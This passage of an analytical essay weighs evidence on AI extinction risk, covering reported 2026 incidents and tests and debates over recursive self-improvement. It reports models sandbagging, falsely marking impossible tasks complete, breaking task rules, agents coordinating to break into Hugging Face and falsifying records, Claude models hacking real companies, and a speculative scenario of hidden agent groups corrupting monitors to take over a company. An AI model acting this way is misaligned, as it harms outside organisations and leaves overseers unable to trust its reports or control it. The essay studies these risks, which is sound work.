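The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. A superintelligence might find a method that no human analyst has thought of.

History gives this reply some support. A military analyst in 1900 couldn't have listed nuclear weapons as a future threat, because nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. Critch and Tsimerman's five-category taxonomy doesn't solve the problem either. They say that any omnicidal event would fall into at least one category, but a category can include methods that nobody knows about.

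Taken by itself, the reply is impossible to refute. If analysts ruled out a hundred routes, there might be a hundred and first. RAND's hypothesis has the opposite weakness, since one good example could refute it but no number of failed examples could prove it. The probability that a hostile AI could kill everyone has two parts:

P(a listed route works) + P(only an unlisted route works).

Studies like RAND's can reduce the first part but can't do much about the second. Someone who already believes that a superintelligence could do almost anything will consider the second part large whatever the analysts find.

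Evidence has some bearing on the second part, because an unlisted route would still have to obey the laws of physics and reach people on every continent. The AI would also have to learn enough about the world to make the route work. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, much as MIRI does, that there is no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. But an AI smarter than humans may still need to run experiments.

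Experiments take time and equipment, and other people might notice them. Physicists understood the principle of the atomic bomb by 1940, but the United States needed several more years and over 100,000 workers to build one. It kept the purpose secret from most of those workers, so people don't always notice what a large project is for.

A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do if it made good use of simulations, as MIRI expects. Researchers could test whether AI is moving in that direction by giving successive models the same kinds of harmless but unfamiliar laboratory problems and counting how many experiments each model needs to solve them, compared with human experts. If models kept needing about as many as the experts, a way of killing everyone that isn't on RAND's list would probably be slow and leave people time to notice it. If the number fell sharply with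 each generation, RAND's list of known dangers would become a poorer guide to what AI could do.

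## How AI models behave in tests and real incidents

Having the means to kill people matters only if an AI, or a person directing it, would use them. The argument that AI could end humanity assumes that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended. Researchers can test that assumption on existing models, and a good deal of new evidence appeared in 2026.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), an official review published at the start of the year, summarizes the research on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel, but the experts alone decided what to write.

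The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of deception in AI models. A blog summary, Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), describes two examples. In one, researchers told models that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities might lead to restrictions, and some models then did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the other, models that were given unrealistic tasks marked them as complete instead of reporting that they couldn't do them. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

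The sandbagging result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers gave the models a reason to underperform. It shows that some models will act on such a reason, but not that they would look for one. Models falsely reported success without being given a reason to do so.

The review still judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, Axios reported. It defined loss of control fairly broadly. According to ASIS International, the term means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and that regaining control may be expensive. Five months later, an incident at OpenAI came close to fitting that definition.

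### Models that broke rules they had noticed

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that all five leading models it studied had cheated in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule.

According to a Chinese report on the study, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), the highest rate of the five models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, 7.8%. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to search for cheating and that model could have missed some.

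Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its written reasoning about forbidden actions, then took them anyway. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked. AISI cautioned that none of this implies a human-like intention to deceive, and thought the rate of cheating depended heavily on how a company trains its models.

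Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for this behavior, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. It is older than chatbots. In an example OpenAI often uses, from about a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect the same targets again and again and never finished the race. The developers wanted it to win races but had rewarded it for points, so it pursued points. This is a very small example of the kind of unintended goal the argument requires.

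### The attack on Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with some of their safeguards off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

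Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool an automated scorer. Many had been given tasks with no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks without the attack.

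Three findings make the incident more worrying than an ordinary case of cheating:

- The agents' written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the agents active on their message board at its height joined in anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the attack malicious and declined.
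- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
- Agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries from these trials.

The false entries were small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a shorter account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These motives differ, but people might rely on the same records and be misled by them.

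The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model themselves, and agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training. They also had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

People regained control. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. The incident was therefore a serious accident rather than a loss of control. But the response was slow. An OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating in late May, and the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realize what it meant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least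 a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic announced that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It later found a fourth that this search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

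Anthropic analyzed the cases in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

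| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Looked into it, wrongly decided that it was in a copy of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped |
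| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, took user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It instead blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

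The evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed what they saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same computer outputs without the rest of the task. Opus 4.7 behaved better, going ahead with the attack far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.

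Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also noted that the models sometimes tried to stop. These findings count against the more frightening interpretations. However, when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterward, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if it had been told that no outside observer would see its answers. Investigators therefore can't rely on the model's account alone, although this isn't concealment during the incident itself.

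The finding also doesn't cover a fifth case, which AISI reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't explain that case. And Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to let METR examine the four cases independently.

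In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these results don't show what they would do on a real network.

Since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems, the cause is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one company's training.

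### A harder target

An AI model that cheats does more damage if it is also skilled at hacking. On December 1, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike most hacking exercises, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for the player to find, and its designers reviewed its security as a real company would.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts without human help. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. The institute says in its blog post on the test that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded.

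The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would have none of these advantages. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

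The result is evidence about whether an AI could prevail over human opposition, but not about unintended goals, because the models broke in on AISI's instructions. It also changes what the other evidence means. AISI warned in July that if models cheat at the same rate but become much better at hacking, their cheating causes more harm.

### How often agents cheat on ordinary work

All the incidents so far happened when people asked a model to hack something. The security startup Gray Swan tests agents on more ordinary jobs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, includes a cheating test of 20 models and reports the average share of runs in which each one cheated.

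*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

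| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One model cheated almost 80 times as often as another, and the rates for Google's models ranged from 8% to 63%. Such large differences would be unlikely if cheating were an unavoidable result of how companies train AI. Companies can evidently reduce this behavior a great deal, which counts against the claim that training will almost certainly fail. But low rates don't show that companies have removed the underlying goal, since a model could learn to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers look for. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to make that harder.

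Success at ordinary work may not carry over to other settings. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model at the top of the table, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Gray Swan classifies cheating as loss of control, even when the cheating consists of deleting a file. The reasoning, judging by the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that small cheats predict big ones. Anthropic research from August, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

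Even 0.8% adds up when a company runs many agents. If each run were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

But agents that can see each other's work aren't independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, although the same agents rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. This may help explain how hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, and it suggests that a rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to how a large group will behave.

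Evidence from real use is plentiful but of poor quality. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports from users who say their agents misbehaved. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that followed instructions. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. The most common complaint is overeagerness, where the agent did more than the user wanted.

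### Early takeover or bad plumbing?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) concludes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier.

The percentage is hard to take literally because nobody knows how long the road is, but the argument behind it is more specific. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. If such a group drew in newer models and corrupted the systems that monitor them, it might gradually take over the company, and later the governments and armies that depended on the company's products. Cotra also thinks the agents in July could easily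 have hidden from people if they hadn't been so focused on the scorer.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thinks the debate over existential risk has slid too far into science fiction, 凤凰网 reports. He describes the Hugging Face incident as essentially an agent doing a cybersecurity task in a poorly secured test environment. In the same report, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber says that many people confuse AI as a tool with AI that sets its own goals. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, similarly calls the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting, and raises the possibility that marketing played a part.

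Much of this is true. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened in properly isolated test environments, and that the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But weak security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

Gomez's description fits Opus 4.7, which had instructions to attack a company and no list of forbidden targets, but it fits the OpenAI agents poorly. Their instructions were to use one particular weakness in one program, and they spent days looking for a way around that instruction so they could get the score without doing the assigned task.

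On the other hand, Cotra's side has to explain why nothing in these incidents looks like an ambition that lasts beyond the test. One reader who commented on Cotra's essay asked whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since communicating and hiding information can simply be useful to a system that is trying very hard to finish a task. The comment was meant to make the behavior sound less alarming, but it is also a fair summary of instrumental convergence. The argument that AI could cause human extinction does not require an AI to want anything more than to finish its task.

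### What would tell them apart

The two sides make different predictions, and researchers can already check several of them.

| What researchers could observe | If the problem is task pressure and weak security | If the agent has a goal its developers didn't intend | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the agent that the target is off limits | It stops | It looks for a reason to continue | Mixed: clues stopped Opus 4.7 in many runs, but Mythos 5 needed unambiguous proof |
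| The task is possible, or the agent may give up | Cheating mostly disappears | Cheating continues | Mixed: impossible tasks drove the Hugging Face attack, but agents also cheat on ordinary work |
| What the agent gathers | Only what the task requires | Access and resources that would help with almost anything | Some OpenAI agents gathered access for the group and neglected their own tasks |
| Whom the agent deceives | Nobody, or an automated scorer | People who might stop it | Mostly the scorer |
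| Someone cuts off its access | It stops or reports the problem | It tries to get back in | Some agents that lost access to Hugging Face waited or told the others |

The last two rows matter most for the risk of extinction. An AI can cheat on a test by fooling only the scorer, but to become unstoppable it would have to hide from people and get around their attempts to cut it off. A well-documented case of agents doing that for a purpose unconnected to any task would be very hard to reconcile with Gomez's view. If several generations of more capable agents never did it, even with good opportunities, Cotra's forecast would look much too alarming.

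The second row is the easiest to investigate. A company could give thousands of agents the same impossible tasks, tell half of them that an honest report of failure would earn full marks, and count how many in each half still looked for a way to cheat. It should include failed attempts in the count, because a well-built test environment would stop an escape whether or not the agent had a dangerous goal. A record of no escapes might just mean that the company had fixed its security.

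## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

How long researchers have to run such tests depends on how quickly AI improves. According to the most urgent warnings, progress will soon become much faster because AI will do more and more of the research. This process, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next, is called recursive self-improvement. Paul Christiano gave it as a main reason for fearing a loss of control within three years, and Dario Amodei also based his call to slow down on it.

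The argument that AI could end humanity doesn't strictly need AI to speed up its own development. A superintelligence built through 40 years of ordinary research could be as dangerous as one built in two. But in 40 years people could study many generations of weaker AI and learn from what went wrong with each. If a new generation arrived every few weeks, nobody could finish testing one before the next replaced it.

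AI companies are trying to use AI to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the document Anthropic filed before selling shares and concludes that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan. Having this plan doesn't show that it will work, and neither does the fact that AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. Evidence for a loop has to show that progress has sped up, that AI is the cause, and that the speed-up keeps growing.

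### When growth runs away

Growth runs away only if each doubling of AI ability makes the next doubling come sooner. Better AI gets through research faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling also takes more work than the last. The balance between the two is

next doubling time = last doubling time × (growth in the work needed) ÷ (growth in research speed).

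Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling makes research twice as fast, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. Now suppose there aren't enough chips to run all the experiments AI proposes, so each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast. The three doublings then take 12, 15 and 18.75 months.

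The second series finishes its third doubling in month 46, when AI is 8 times as capable as at the start. By then, AI in the first series has doubled ten times and is about 1,000 times as capable. (The first series can't continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 48 months. Something must eventually break the pattern, such as the time it takes to train a model.) AI helps with the research in both series, so we can't tell which one we are in just by showing that it helps.

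In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used past data to compare how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. Software had probably improved faster. In their model, this means that if AI could do all the research, progress would keep accelerating even without more chips. They thought a shortage of computing power and long training runs would slow this down but might not prevent it, because better methods also make experiments need less computing power.

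The weakness of this method is that computing power grew every year along with the number of researchers. If much of the past improvement came from the added computing power, extra AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the model predicts.

The technologist Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Part of his case was that nobody could see runaway acceleration in the data. Less than six weeks after he published, METR reported on data that outsiders hadn't been able to see.

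### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

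The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
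| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

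METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But it also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" that it may become able to.

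The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since a faster race is one of the things people fear, but the redactions also left a company that was about to sell shares in control of what investors and the public could see.

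METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The 80% deserves less confidence than the doubling, because METR calls it a guess and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

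Asking staff how much AI helps them would be simpler but less reliable. METR (2026) explained in May that people may report large gains on tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing without it. If AI lets a researcher make 20 charts in the time one used to take, and only two are useful, the researcher works 20 times as fast but produces at most twice the value.

Controlled trials have their own problem, because they will underestimate AI's effect if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. In February, METR (2026) found that developers were reluctant to attempt some tasks without AI, and one compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Measuring how fast the models improve avoids both problems, but makes it harder to establish what caused the improvement.

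### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

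In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed more doubt in a confidential version that METR's team could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

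At the start of November, Anthropic's share filing said that the company "may imminently meet" it. An amended filing on November 10 said that Anthropic had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the team, thinks observed progress had already reached the threshold. Both readings are possible because METR compared the past year with an average rate from 2024 and 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that fastest rate was higher than METR's average, the same progress is a smaller multiple of it.

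The filing is therefore a forecast by the people who know Anthropic's models best. They might be sued if they misled investors, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but it was also attractive news for potential buyers of the shares.

### Why a doubling of speed isn't a runaway loop

Suppose AI ability used to double every 12 months and now doubles every 6. If it keeps doubling every 6 months, progress is twice as fast as before but is no longer accelerating. A runaway loop requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and a single comparison between one year and the period before it can't show that.

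The pace of AI progress has also changed before, when AI was contributing far less to the research. METR used to estimate that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 7 months, which is about threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that in newer data it doubled about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on, or about tenfold a year, though part of the change may come from how METR measured it. Few people would say that this speedup proved AI was improving itself.

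Cotra argues that the doubling at Anthropic is nevertheless "a much bigger deal than it might sound". More capable AI comes from more computing power and better methods. If each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes 9 (3²) times as much labor. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, while Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

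The two figures agree more closely than one would expect from such a rough model and unreliable self-reports. If 10 is about right, AI is doing a huge amount of work at Anthropic, but that extra work has only doubled the pace. Cotra notes that AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. If it grows faster than that and the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

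Tom Davidson, who had found a runaway loop likely in the 2025 study with Eth, is more cautious about the new evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links:

- Better AI supplies more research labor. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
- More labor adds to the total research effort, even if computing power doesn't grow any faster. He has changed his mind only slightly here. The report counts against the view that labor is almost useless without more chips, but not against the view that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace.
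- More research effort produces better AI. This looks a bit stronger than before.

Davidson concludes that the evidence points toward accelerating progress but "could still go either way". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Davidson gives this finding less weight because METR wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

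### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Five days after METR's report, the group behind *AI 2027* moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

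METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They attribute to AI 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure, or about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. That speed-up put the real world five months ahead of their scenario.

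They then predicted the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median was February 2027. The predicted date was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would be better evidence of a loop than the doubling itself, because it would show AI's contribution growing within six months. But both numbers are uncertain. If Anthropic were progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, which METR wouldn't find surprising, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, almost no rise from 1.2. The various methods also provide little independent support, because most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they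 doubt these would change the main conclusions.

The group has changed its dates several times, as Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show:

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
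| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The first two dates come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which described the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The next two come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The rows don't form a single series because the milestones differ, but the forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

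Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, and revisions in both directions are a better sign than a date that only moves later. But a median that can move by more than a year in a few months is too unstable to use as a deadline. Planning on 2027 would be as much of a mistake as planning on having until 2029 would have been a year earlier.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world.

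"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can train a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and perhaps reorganize departments. Factories similarly needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to change their buildings and working methods first.

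Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs involving the control of AI. They reject a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They also warn that drastic policies meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by worsening inequality. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could agree with them and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%.

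In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that disappointment with a particular model is no reason to accept their thesis. By the same logic, an impressive new model doesn't refute it.

On November 10, 2026, the same day as the AI Futures update, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that how quickly people and organizations change will determine how quickly it has effects. They place themselves between people who want to protect existing institutions from change and people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They include many AI executives and some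 of the industry's fiercest critics in the second group.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Skeptics often end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers instead of relying mainly on alignment.

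Slow adoption protects people from some dangers better than others. An AI can't misuse a power station or a drug factory that nobody has connected it to, and by RAND's reasoning it would need control of physical systems like these to cause extinction. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them, and an AI company can use its own models for research before hospitals adopt them. AI could speed up its own development inside one company for months while the rest of the economy barely changed.

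Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but point out that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks, such as choosing a question worth studying. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Other evidence supports the existence of the gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when success is easy and cheap to verify, AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle on METR's standard set, compared with an expected 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI can handle only a third to a half of the length it can on METR's set, although that difference doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

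The doubling METR found is on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress is fast, so it doesn't refute their argument. The unresolved question is how much of AI research is open-ended. It is easy to measure whether a change to the training method raised a model's scores, and an AI that tried 10,000 changes might not need good judgment about which to try. But each trial uses computing power, so poor judgment matters more when chips are scarce.

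### Measurements that would favor each side

Several of these disagreements are about things that researchers can measure within a year or two.

| What to measure | Favors a runaway loop | Favors Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI ability to double while computing power grows at its usual rate | It keeps getting shorter | It shortens once, then levels off or lengthens |
| AI agents' research papers, judged by experts who don't know who wrote them | Reviewers start to accept them | Reviewers keep rejecting them while test scores rise |
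| The gap between easily verified and open-ended tasks | It closes | It stays wide or grows |
| Important research ideas at AI companies | Most come from AI without human direction | Most still come from people, even if AI writes all the code |
| Time between a new ability and its wide use in fields such as medicine | It falls to months | It remains years |

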